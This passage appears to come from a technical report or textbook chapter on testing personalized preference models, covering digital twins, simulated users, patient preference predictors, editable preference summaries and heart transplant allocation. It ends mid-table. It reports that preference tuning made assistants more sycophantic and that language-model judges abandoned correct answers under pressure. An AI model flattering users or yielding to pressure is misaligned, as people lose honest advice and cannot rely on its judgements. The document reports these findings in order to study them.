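Researchers often report this ratio, particularly for digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as specific people would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the practice of dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's agreement with themselves two weeks later. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building such twins, reports accuracy at 87% of the retest benchmark, although the plain accuracy was about 72%. The ratio shows whether a twin predicts someone's answers as well as their own earlier answers do, but not how much of the person's preferences the twin has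 captured.

The ceiling calculation assumes that lapses are independent and equally common on every question. Suppose instead that the renter has a firm answer to 64% of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest. Retest agreement is again 82%, which is 64% plus half of 36%. But the best possible model now scores only 82%, and a model that scores 81% correctly predicts 98% of the renter's firm answers. Retest agreement of 82% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 82% to 90%.

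Asking each question two or three times can't distinguish these two possibilities. Asking four times could, because the answers would split evenly on 5% of questions under the first and 14% under the second. Unequal error rates make little difference for people like those in the kidney studies, who gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy cases and 87% on contested ones. With equal numbers of each, the true ceiling would be 93.0% and the formula would give 93.4%.

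Dependent errors can make the estimated ceiling too high or too low. It will be too high if renters repeat answers they remember. If they change their minds before the retest, it will be too low for answers from the original session, and a good model could exceed it.

### What a score has to beat

A high score can also come from easy questions. If rents and commutes vary independently, one flat is better on both in half of all random pairs. Any model that favours cheap flats near work will get those right, provided the renter answers carefully. Suppose that in 100 random pairs, 50 are trade-offs, where the cheaper flat has the longer commute. A model that picks at random on those 50 will still score about 75% overall. If the average renter's weights predict 30 of the trade-offs and this renter's own weights predict 35, the overall scores are 80% and 85%. On the trade-offs alone they are 60%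 and 70%, which better shows what the personal model adds.

For a personalized system, the most important baseline is a model of the average person. In the kidney studies, models of different people agreed on about three quarters of pairs, so even a stranger's model would seem fairly accurate. Another useful baseline uses only one attribute. If "choose the cheaper flat" predicts a renter's answers as well as the full model does, the estimated weight on the commute has not yet been shown to improve the predictions. For questions with several possible answers, the analyst should also check how often the most common answer would be right.

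Test pairs should resemble the decisions the software will face. A renter with a shortlist of five good flats needs help with close comparisons, so a test on random pairs will exaggerate how useful the model is. But a wrong prediction is harmless when the renter values the two flats almost equally, so the analyst can ask how much the difference matters to the renter and report the answers alongside the model's accuracy.

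If the software uses the model's probabilities, they need their own test, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. For someone who says yes 70% of the time, always predicting a 70% chance of yes scores 0.21, and always predicting 100% scores 0.30. The Brier score therefore does not reward overconfidence, unlike the scoring method in the GPT-4 interview study.

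### Returning after two years

The average person's model turned out to be hard to beat in a large test of personalized language models. The PRISM dataset mentioned earlier contains people's scores for AI replies from 2023. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited the participants back in 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which:

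- **Untuned:** the small model as Meta released it.
- **Pooled tuning:** the same model with further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- **Individual tuning:** the same further training, plus a short code learned for each person from their own ratings.
- **Profile:** an untuned model with a description of the person in its instructions. Some participants got a larger model for this version.

Participants had four conversations, including one about their emotional wellbeing, a topic the 2023 study had not covered. In each, they wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four versions' replies, then talked to all four versions for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked and rated the versions and named the most they would pay for a week's subscription, though they didn't actually pay.

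| Measure | Individual tuning | Pooled tuning | Untuned | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best first reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, compared with untuned | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, compared with untuned | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from pooled tuning, which trains on everyone's ratings. Individual tuning added only about 1.5 points out of 100, and its lead over pooled tuning in the rankings after full conversations was not statistically significant. Changes in taste over two years probably don't explain the small gain, because 92% of participants said that their 2023 description of what they wanted from AI still applied. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled tuning may already adapt to people indirectly, because people with different tastes ask about different things and a model can learn what the people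 who raise a given topic tend to like.

The poor result for profiles is limited evidence about personalization in general, because the models were small, the researchers had not optimized the instructions, and the profile version gave the shortest replies. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Individual tuning still had a significant advantage over the untuned model after the researchers adjusted for length.

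Tuning also made the model more sycophantic. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score the replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuned versions scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that showed more of each of these traits. With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity.

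A renter could therefore prefer one housing assistant to another partly because it praised their plans. People's immediate preference for an assistant is not enough to show that its advice suits them. Designers should also test the recommendations without the conversation, for example by showing the renter two flats, one chosen by each assistant, without saying which assistant chose which.

The best version also depended on how the researchers measured preference. Ratings and stated prices agreed on a participant's top version 72% of the time. The researchers also looked at which version a person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each, but these behavioural measures matched what people said only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The behavioural measures are doubtful signs of preference, since people may also write more when an assistant has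 misunderstood them. Still, a developer who relied on them would often have picked a different version from the one the participant said was best.

### Simulated users in the same experiment

Experiments like this are expensive, so developers often use simulated users, programs that answer in place of people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. In one condition, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four versions. In the other, it held its own conversations and then ranked the versions.

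| Who ranked the versions | Named the participant's favourite | Rank agreement (1 = identical, 0 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant, judging by their own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Averaged over all participants, the simulated users reproduced the popularity of the four versions almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But a high correlation across four points is easy to get when two of them are well ahead of the others. The simulated users who read the real conversations could tell good versions from bad ones, but they ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning, the reverse of what people preferred. The experiment was meant to settle that close comparison.

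The 68.8% is the agreement between each person's ratings and rankings in the same session. People who had just made one judgement could easily keep the other consistent with it, so agreement would probably be lower in a retest on another day. A model that predicted each person's usual favourite could in principle score above 68.8%, because both the ratings and the rankings contain errors. The simulated users were so far below 68.8% that neither point changes the conclusion.

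Some of their errors were systematic. When GPT-4o had held its own conversations, it ranked the version listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. People chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Developers can cancel out this bias in the totals by randomizing the order, as the researchers did, but it still distorts individual predictions.

The conversations were different too. The simulated users preferred safe topics such as remote work, while real people also brought up abortion and immigration. The simulated users also flattered the assistant far more than real people did, and the assistant's replies were in turn more sycophantic. A developer who tests only on simulated users therefore tests the assistant in situations that real users rarely create.

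### Digital twins and newer simulators

GPT-4o is an old model, and a short profile contains little information about a person. Digital twins get much more. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave each twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and online privacy, which produced 164 outcomes to compare.

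The researchers scored accuracy by closeness. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that predicts 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. This measure is generous, as the baselines show:

| Information given to the language model (GPT-4.1) | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
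| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. Giving the model a person's full set of answers instead of only their demographics did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who answer 2 and 4. If the demographic twins both answer 3, each is off by one. If the full twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but they put the two people in the right order.

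The correlation matters more for identifying who would most welcome a service, and the accuracy matters more for predicting what one person would answer. Neither was high. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to what the model answered with no personal information than to what the people they represented answered. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

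*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports more success in its current version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later. The researchers withheld from Claude the answers it had to predict, and removed survey questions that overlapped closely with others or with the interview.

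| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common survey answer, or average choice in the game | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

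On the survey, giving Claude the interview and the person's other answers raised its accuracy to 13.5 points above that of guessing the most common answer. The person's own answers two weeks later were 20.2 points above that baseline, though this is a benchmark and not a ceiling, for the reasons given earlier. Claude's gain is large and clearly reflects the individual. With this information, its predictions matched the person on 73% of questions and a simulation that knew nothing about them on 64%. With demographics alone, they matched the person on 61% and the simulation on 75%.

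The results of the games are a reason for caution in decision support. No amount of information about the person made Claude's predictions more accurate than guessing the average choice, even though people were fairly consistent from one occasion to the next. Claude tended to predict choices closer to the ones that would earn the most money than the choices people made. People's accounts of themselves apparently did not reveal what they would do with real money at stake.

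These results may be compatible because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Park, Zou and colleagues predicted survey answers from an interview and survey answers on related subjects, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, often far from anything in the twins' data. This explanation is tentative, because the studies also used different models and different measures of accuracy. It suggests testing a simulated user on questions as far from its data as the ones it will have to answer in use.

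A simpler model may predict a person's answers as well as a language model does. Park, Zou and colleagues trained decision trees on demographics and other survey answers. The trees predicted 72.6% of answers, almost the same as Claude, but they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) makes a stronger comparison. Language models that saw 20 of a person's choices between patients hardly improved at predicting the rest, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82%.

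For repeated choices of one kind, a simulated user has to predict a person's choices better than an ordinary model fitted to that person's own answers. Simulated users are useful for finding faults in an interview, such as questions that never change the recommendation, before anyone takes it, but they can't replace the final test with people.

### Choices with real consequences

Health researchers have compared the predictions of discrete choice experiments with what people later did, such as whether they took up a vaccine or a screening test. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of six studies. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up the option on offer (margin of error 81% to 92%), but of only 34% of those who turned it down (23% to 46%).

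These rates would lead a planner to expect far too much demand for an unpopular service. The table applies them to three imaginary services:

| People who really take it up | Predicted take-up | Correct predictions | Correct if one predicts the majority choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 45% | 80% |
| 50% | 77% | 61% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 77% | 80% |

The rates would probably differ between services, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that a model can be 88% correct and still do worse than predicting the same choice for everyone. Reports of tests on real choices should give the results for acceptances and refusals separately.

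The evidence is also thin. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025) reviewed the question again in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* and found only one earlier systematic review, by Quaife and colleagues, which covers research up to August 2015.

A preference model can be right about what a person wants and still wrongly predict what they will do. Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, so some people probably overstate their interest. Others may sincerely want a screening test but miss it because the clinic closes before they finish work. A hospital deciding how many nurses to hire needs to predict what both groups will do. Software that advises patients should doubt the first group's answers but help the second group find evening appointments.

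When people have already used a similar service, the planner can adjust the model so that its predicted take-up matches actual take-up, then use it to estimate the effect of a change such as longer opening hours. This adjustment corrects the total but doesn't show which individuals the model gets wrong. To find that out, the researchers have to link each person's answers to their later choice.

### Patients who cannot be asked

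The strongest tests are impossible for some people, such as unconscious patients. Doctors usually ask a relative what such a patient would have wanted. A patient preference predictor is a model that predicts this from data, either about people in general or about the patient.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can fully validate a prediction of what a patient who can't decide would want. The patient can't confirm it and may have left no record of their wishes. If they die, nobody can check the prediction with them later, and if they recover, the illness may have changed what they want. The best available test is to ask people who can still decide what they would want in an imaginary illness, and compare their answers with the predictions. Researchers can also study patients who are close to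 losing the ability to decide, and ask them again if they recover it.

Relatives' predictions are the natural baseline, and they are often wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives answered separately about imaginary situations, more than 90% of which involved treatment to save or prolong the patient's life. In studies covered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71% and the range was 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, relatives who had already discussed the patient's wishes made considerably better predictions, so such relatives are a harder baseline for a model to beat.

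*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working machine-learning predictor. Its developers used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built three models, one using demographics, one using data likely to be in medical records, and one using a richer set that included personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

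Whether 70.6% is impressive also depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 70% did, predicting "yes" for everybody would do almost as well. Predicting better than a partner is an achievement, but a model should also do better than always guessing the most common answer before it influences anyone's treatment.

Earp and colleagues go further and propose a language model trained on the patient's own messages and records. They argue that this is feasible by citing an accuracy of about 85% from the study by Park, Zou and colleagues. According to Peng and colleagues, that figure was the simulation's accuracy divided by how consistently the person gave the same answers. In the current version of the study, the interview-based simulation matches 69.4% of survey answers. The difference matters for a decision about life support, because a reader could take 85% to mean that the model is wrong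 about only one answer in seven.

An early prototype of the personalized predictor agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. That figure is not directly comparable with the 70.6% for resuscitation, since easier questions would raise agreement. Agreement would also be weaker evidence of accurate prediction if participants saw the prediction before giving their own answer.

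Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a system can look more personal than it is. If a patient once wrote to a friend that they would never want to live on a ventilator, the family should read the message itself and learn when and why the patient wrote it. If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on what people in general want, but may express it in the patient's own style. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the relevant messages and shows them word for word.

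Peng and colleagues' results make the second half of this objection plausible, since their twins were not significantly more accurate than models with only demographic facts. Developers can test this directly by giving the predictor another patient's messages. If its accuracy stays the same, the personal data aren't helping. The first half is less convincing, because people may leave many small clues that aren't obvious from any single message. For example, Claude inferred some survey answers that the interviews never stated, such as that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. We don't know whether it could infer a wish about life support in the same way.

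Even a correct prediction can go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A model based on what someone wrote at 50 may be accurate for that age but wrong by the time they are 75.

Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal that would avoid much of the difficulty. While the person can still decide, the predictor would draft their instructions for future care, and the person would approve or change each answer. This would let the person correct guesses that nobody could check later.

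## Showing people their model and letting them correct it

A patient reviewing a draft of their care instructions can find mistakes that no test on their answers would reveal. Similarly, if every quiet flat a renter was asked about was also close to work, a model that ignores noise could still predict their held-out answers. But a renter who cares about noise would object immediately on reading that it doesn't matter to them.

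People may also object to an accurate description of how they choose. A volunteer who chooses between kidney patients might learn that their answers imply a penalty for patients without children, and decide that no hospital should act on it. The penalty helps the model predict the volunteer's answers, so held-out accuracy can't detect the volunteer's objection.

### What to show

| What the person sees | What they can easily correct | What they may miss |
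|---|---|---|
| Weights, as exchange rates | "I'd pay more than €6 to save a minute" | Thresholds and missing attributes |
| Rules, as a diagram | The order of the attributes | Exceptions, if the diagram is large |
| Sentences, such as "You like quiet flats" | A preference that points the wrong way | How much the preference counts |
| Predicted choices | A wrong prediction | The reason for it |
| A recommendation with reasons | A fact or attribute that the reasons leave out | Errors that affect only other recommendations |

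Allen and colleagues' 2019 rule-based prototype asks people to choose between cars, then draws a lexicographic tree with the most important attribute at the top. The user can move an attribute up or down, or reorder its values. In one example, a user moves purchase price above number of seats and ranks a medium price above a low one. The software then fits a new tree that must respect both edits. The prototype can also fit many trees and combine their votes, but it then displays only a few typical ones, so a user might correct a tree that has little influence on the result. The researchers did not test the prototype with users.

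*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PASTEL, a program that lets people give feedback on an AI system's rules instead of its individual decisions. The user chooses the better of two decision trees that could control the system. PASTEL describes each tree by four features, such as its performance and its size, and learns a weight for each feature. It then generates new trees that score well on those weights. The user can inspect the weights, so a lender could see, for instance, that the program gives fairness a weight of 0.8 and the approval rate 0.3.

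The researchers tested PASTEL on two simple games with 35 sets of simulated preferences. On a scale from 0 for the worst achievable tree to 1 for the best, its trees scored 0.98 after 40 questions in one game and 0.99 after 20 in the other. This shows that the search works, but the simulated users cared only about the four features that PASTEL measured. No real person looked at the weights, so the test doesn't show whether people can spot a wrong one.

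### What a correction does to the model

Suppose a renter's answers give the commute a weight of 2.5, with a standard error of 1. If rent has a weight of 5, a minute off the commute is worth €6 a month. The renter sees this figure and says it should be €12, which implies a commute weight of 5. The software can treat that statement as a constraint and set the weight to 5 whatever the answers imply. But then, as with the permanent cuts described earlier, later answers can't reveal a mistake.

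The software can also treat the statement as a prior, which later answers can outweigh. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the statement and the answers count equally, and the weight becomes 3.75, or €9 a minute. With a standard deviation of 2, the weight is 3, or €7.20.

A constraint makes sense for a firm limit, such as the highest rent someone can afford. A prior is better for how much an attribute matters to someone, because people state this imprecisely.

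Neither method helps if the renter points out that the model doesn't consider whether a flat is on the ground floor. The software then needs a new attribute and new questions, because the old questions didn't cover floors.

### Turning choices into sentences

Films and moral dilemmas come with no obvious list of attributes to show anyone. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used a language model to create one. Their method has five steps:

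1. **Collect reasons.** The program picks 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. For each pair, the language model writes five reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other.
2. **Condense the reasons.** The language model groups them into about 50 themes, then turns the main themes into dimensions, which serve as attributes. Each has a name and a description of its two ends. "Privacy", for example, runs from sharing personal experiences publicly to keeping them private. The researchers used ten dimensions for each topic.
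3. **Score the options.** The language model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into scores.
4. **Connect the scores to the text.** A neural network represents the text of each option as 4,096 numbers. The program finds the combination of these numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension, which lets it score new options without asking the language model again.
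5. **Ask, then show.** The person chooses between two options. The program then displays a statement about each of the three dimensions on which the options differed most, such as "You aren't into action intensity." The person edits the statements and goes on to the next choice.

The researchers tried two kinds of editing. In one, people could only affirm or remove each statement. In the other, they could change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

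The program turns the edits into a list of weights, w̄, by averaging the values of the statements about each dimension. A removed statement counts as zero. If four statements about humour have values of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the person removes the last two, the average falls from 1.5 to 1. The program then chooses the weights w that minimize

−sum over choices of log σ(w·(chosen option − rejected option)) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

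The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood, and the second is the penalty on large weights. The third pulls the weights towards w̄, the weights implied by the edits, and μ sets the strength of the pull. The program first rescales w̄ to the same overall size as the weights estimated from choices alone, so that μ reflects how far to trust the edits relative to the choices.

The last two terms together are equivalent to a normal prior. For moral dilemmas, the live software used λ = 0.01 and μ = 2, which centres the prior almost exactly on w̄ with a standard deviation of 0.7. Reducing μ to 0.1 would increase the standard deviation to 3 and make the choices count for much more.

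The method has two weaknesses. First, each statement is based on a single choice rather than on everything the program has learned. If someone affirms every statement, w̄ is just an average of what they chose, and the fit uses the same evidence twice. Second, removing "You love action intensity" has the same effect whether the person merely likes action or hates it.

### People preferred summaries that predicted no better

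Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Each participant made 20 choices. A third of the participants saw no statements, a third could affirm or remove statements, and a third could change the statements' strength. The researchers measured accuracy by repeatedly leaving out one choice and predicting it from the others.

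Participants who edited statements then compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their edits and one from a model that ignored them. In the table, a positive preference score means people favoured the summary based on their edits.

| What changed | Accuracy gain, best settings (points) | Accuracy gain, live settings (points) | Preference for the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|
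| **Moral dilemmas** | | | |
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | 8.1 | 7.3 | – |
| Affirm or remove statements | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Change their strength | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| **Films** | | | |
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | 6.8 | 4.6 | – |
| Affirm or remove statements | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| Change their strength | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.37 |

The named dimensions predicted more accurately than ten random combinations of 4,096 numbers on both topics, but random combinations are easy to beat. A second comparison used the ten combinations along which the options varied most. These predicted about as well as the named dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. The main advantage of names is therefore that people can read and edit them, apparently with no loss of accuracy.

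The edits helped less consistently. Affirming or removing statements added 4.5 points to accuracy for moral dilemmas and nothing for films. These figures come from settings of λ and μ that the researchers chose after the experiment, using other participants' data. The summaries that people saw came from the settings used during the experiment, under which neither kind of edit significantly improved accuracy for films. Yet people preferred the edited summaries about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas.

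Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words. Another possible reason is that participants recognized the statements behind one of the summaries, which they had approved a few minutes earlier. In either case, designers need to test separately whether a person endorses a model and whether it predicts their choices.

Edits made the most difference when people had made only a few choices. As people made more choices, the models with and without edits converged. Anyone applying the method to a new topic also has to set μ, which determines how far to trust the edits, and the researchers recommend doing this with a pilot of about 50 people.

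### Choosing between two models of oneself

Endorsement and accuracy can also diverge in the other direction. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers take donated food to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity wanted software to recommend where each donation should go. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built their own model of how to decide, based on attributes such as travel time, local poverty and the time since an organization's last donation.

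Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of recipients, and the researchers fitted a linear model to these choices. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points for each attribute, tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Most then made another 50 to 100 choices to retrain the fitted model. Before the third session, they answered 50 new comparisons to test both models.

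In that session, participants saw graphs of the two models, labelled only X and Y. A researcher went through every new comparison on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who then picked the model that better represented their beliefs, 10 chose the fitted model and 5 chose their own written rules. Among the 14 people with complete data, the fitted models averaged 83% accuracy and the written rules 78%.

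One representative of a recipient organization chose his own rules over the fitted model, although his rules predicted only 76% of his new answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust the choices he had made case by case, so he saw the model's 90% only as evidence that it reproduced those choices. The other four who chose their own rules mostly objected to what the fitted model had learned, for example that larger organizations should always get more points.

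The fitted model was more accurate partly because the test used the same kind of question as its training data. Many participants had also built the fitted model last, so it was closer to their current thinking.

The software then combined 23 individual models. Each model ranked the possible recipients, and the software added up points for each rank. Staff models together had 46% of the votes, recipients' 24%, volunteers' 19% and donors' 11%, in line with what participants thought fair. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the half of the organizations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's own decisions. The typical distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. However, eight of the 23 models belonged to people who left after the first stage and never reviewed them. A system that relies on people's corrections should record which models their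 owners have checked.

### The person someone would like to be

A member of the charity's staff wrote rules that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time. When she saw both models, she said she had been thinking about ideal matches when she wrote the rules. She chose the model fitted to her choices because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

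Her rules were only slightly less accurate than the fitted model, at 86% compared with 92%, so accuracy alone is not much of a reason to choose one over the other. One of the charity's aims was to distribute food more equally than its staff had been doing. For that purpose, a model of how she thought decisions should be made might have been more useful than a model of how she usually made them.

A similar problem arises when a renter edits their model to say they want to cycle to work, but their past choices contradict this. If the software accepts the edit without question, it may recommend a flat with no bus stop nearby to someone who hates cycling in the rain. If it rejects the edit, it assumes the renter can't change. It should show the renter what it would recommend with and without the edit, and let them decide which version of the model to use.

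### Accepting a wrong description

People who approve a description have not necessarily checked it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 people pairs of AI replies and asked them to pick the better one. On four questions per person, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

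One participant chose a reply that reasonably explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page presented the other reply as their choice, they praised it as accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The replies were unfamiliar and nothing was at stake, so a renter would probably notice more errors in a description of their own wishes. But Wu cites earlier research in which people noticed only a third to a half of similar swaps involving their own moral and political views.

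A description can also seem accurate because it is vague or flattering. In the Barnum effect, people accept general statements as specific to themselves. Participants in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) generally found made-up predictions about their own behaviour convincing, whether the predictions were said to come from AI, astrology or personality tests. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive predictions seemed more valid and more personal.

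Real descriptions can have a similar effect. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then showed them the values an AI had inferred from the conversations. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the AI's predictions agreed only moderately with participants' answers to a standard questionnaire, and it tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system misleads people by appearing to understand them.

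In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) showed people a narrower kind of profile, which described how they liked to be asked questions. Their software builds small applications on request and asks the user about the design. Three people used it for three to four days while it learned their preferences, such as how many questions they wanted and how noticeable these should be. All three broadly recognized their profiles. They preferred adjusting six sliders to ticking individual types of question, and wanted one profile that they could modify for particular tasks.

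A person's history predicted how they felt about questions better than it predicted whether they would answer them. For two of the three people, the personal predictions of whether they would answer had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.26, about the same as always guessing 50%. The interviews also revealed reasons that were not in the profile. One man wanted more questions because he couldn't tell whether the software was looking things up on the internet. A slider would record that he wanted more questions, but a list of the software's sources might have suited him better.

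Designers can use a few simple checks to find out whether people are reading critically:

- **Add another person's description.** If users can't pick their own from the two more often than chance, the descriptions are too general to be worth approving.
- **Include a false statement.** The software can warn users that one statement contradicts their answers, then see whether they find it.
- **Show consequences.** "You value convenience" fits almost anyone. "You would pay €200 more a month to save 30 minutes" is much easier to reject.

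A simulated user is a poor substitute for these checks. Wu also tested language models as judges, and most detected when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. But when openly pressed to change their answers, they usually did, at a median rate of 91% across 13 models.

### Telling a correction from a change of mind

Descriptions can also change the preferences they describe. Wu cites studies in which swapped choices influenced which faces people later preferred and how they intended to vote. If a renter accepts a wrong description and starts choosing to match it, the model will look accurate in a later test. Leading questions from an AI interviewer pose a similar risk, except that here the suggestion seems to have the authority of the person's own answers.

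Editing a model can also help people settle on a view. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, then tried to apply this consistently to new comparisons. New comparisons are a good way to test an edit, but they don't show whether the earlier model was wrong or the volunteer's view had changed.

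To tell these apart, the software needs comparisons on which the old and edited models disagree. Suppose the old model values a minute at €6 a month and the renter changes this to €10. The models then make opposite predictions about a flat that costs €240 more a month and saves 30 minutes, because each minute saved costs €8. The software can look up how the renter answered such questions before seeing the model, then ask similar ones about a week later without showing the description.

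| Earlier answers fit | New answers fit | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited model | The edited model | Correction of a mistake in the fit | Refit the model with the edit and all the answers |
| The old model | The edited model | Change of mind | Keep the edit and give the earlier answers less weight |
| The old model | The old model | An ideal, or a misread description | Show what each model recommends and ask which to use |
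| Neither, because there were no such questions | The edited model | The edit supplied missing information | Keep the edit |

Five new questions are often enough to identify which model the renter follows. If the renter follows one of the models 80% of the time, the majority of five answers will identify it 94% of the time.

The second row can't show whether the renter thought again or went along with the description. Asking for a reason helps, as it does when two answers conflict. To measure the description's influence, designers can have a random half of users answer the new questions before seeing their model. Some people in both groups will have changed their minds anyway. If those who have seen their model move closer to it than the others do, the description is influencing the preferences it was supposed to report.

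## From individual models to a working system: heart transplant allocation

A renter can use their own model as soon as they have corrected it, but a system that allocates donor hearts has to combine many people's preferences, turn them into a policy and apply it to thousands of patients. In 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues carried out most of this process for US heart transplants, from the first question to a simulated policy.

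### Questions about six outcomes

With advice from clinicians, the researchers chose six outcomes of the allocation system. Respondents compared possible results of the whole system instead of comparing individual patients. In one question, option B gained 0.7 more life years per donor heart than option A, or 2,447 more across the country each year, and led to 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list. But it led to 55 fewer transplants for patients from deprived communities. Respondents could pick either option or answer "too close to call".

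The researchers assumed linear utility functions, partly because they had proved that learning more general ones can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They rescaled each outcome to run from 0 to 1 and used only profiles whose squared scores add up to 1. No such profile can score higher than another on every outcome, so every question involves a trade-off. A person's favourite profile has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. With two outcomes and weights in the ratio 4 to 3, for example, the favourite is (0.8, 0.6).

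The search has two phases:

1. **Cutting.** The program asks up to 30 questions, each of which cuts through the centre of the remaining weights. It stops early if the remaining region is small enough.
2. **Elimination.** The program lists millions of candidate profiles and drops those that could not be the favourite under any remaining weights. It then draws a small random sample, has the person sort it through pairwise comparisons, and drops every profile that, given this order, cannot beat the sample's winner. It repeats this until only a few candidates are left to compare directly.

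Cutting is quick but can stall before the weights are precise. Elimination has a proven limit on the expected number of questions, but in simulations it alone needed more than 100 to reach precise weights. Combining the two took fewer questions than using either one. A rival method was about as fast, but when the simulated people made errors, the combination's weights were 30% closer to the true weights.

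Twenty-six people completed the interview. They answered 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74, followed by ten random questions to test the model. The last column of the table uses the average weights and the ranges to calculate exchange rates:

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Worth one life year per heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
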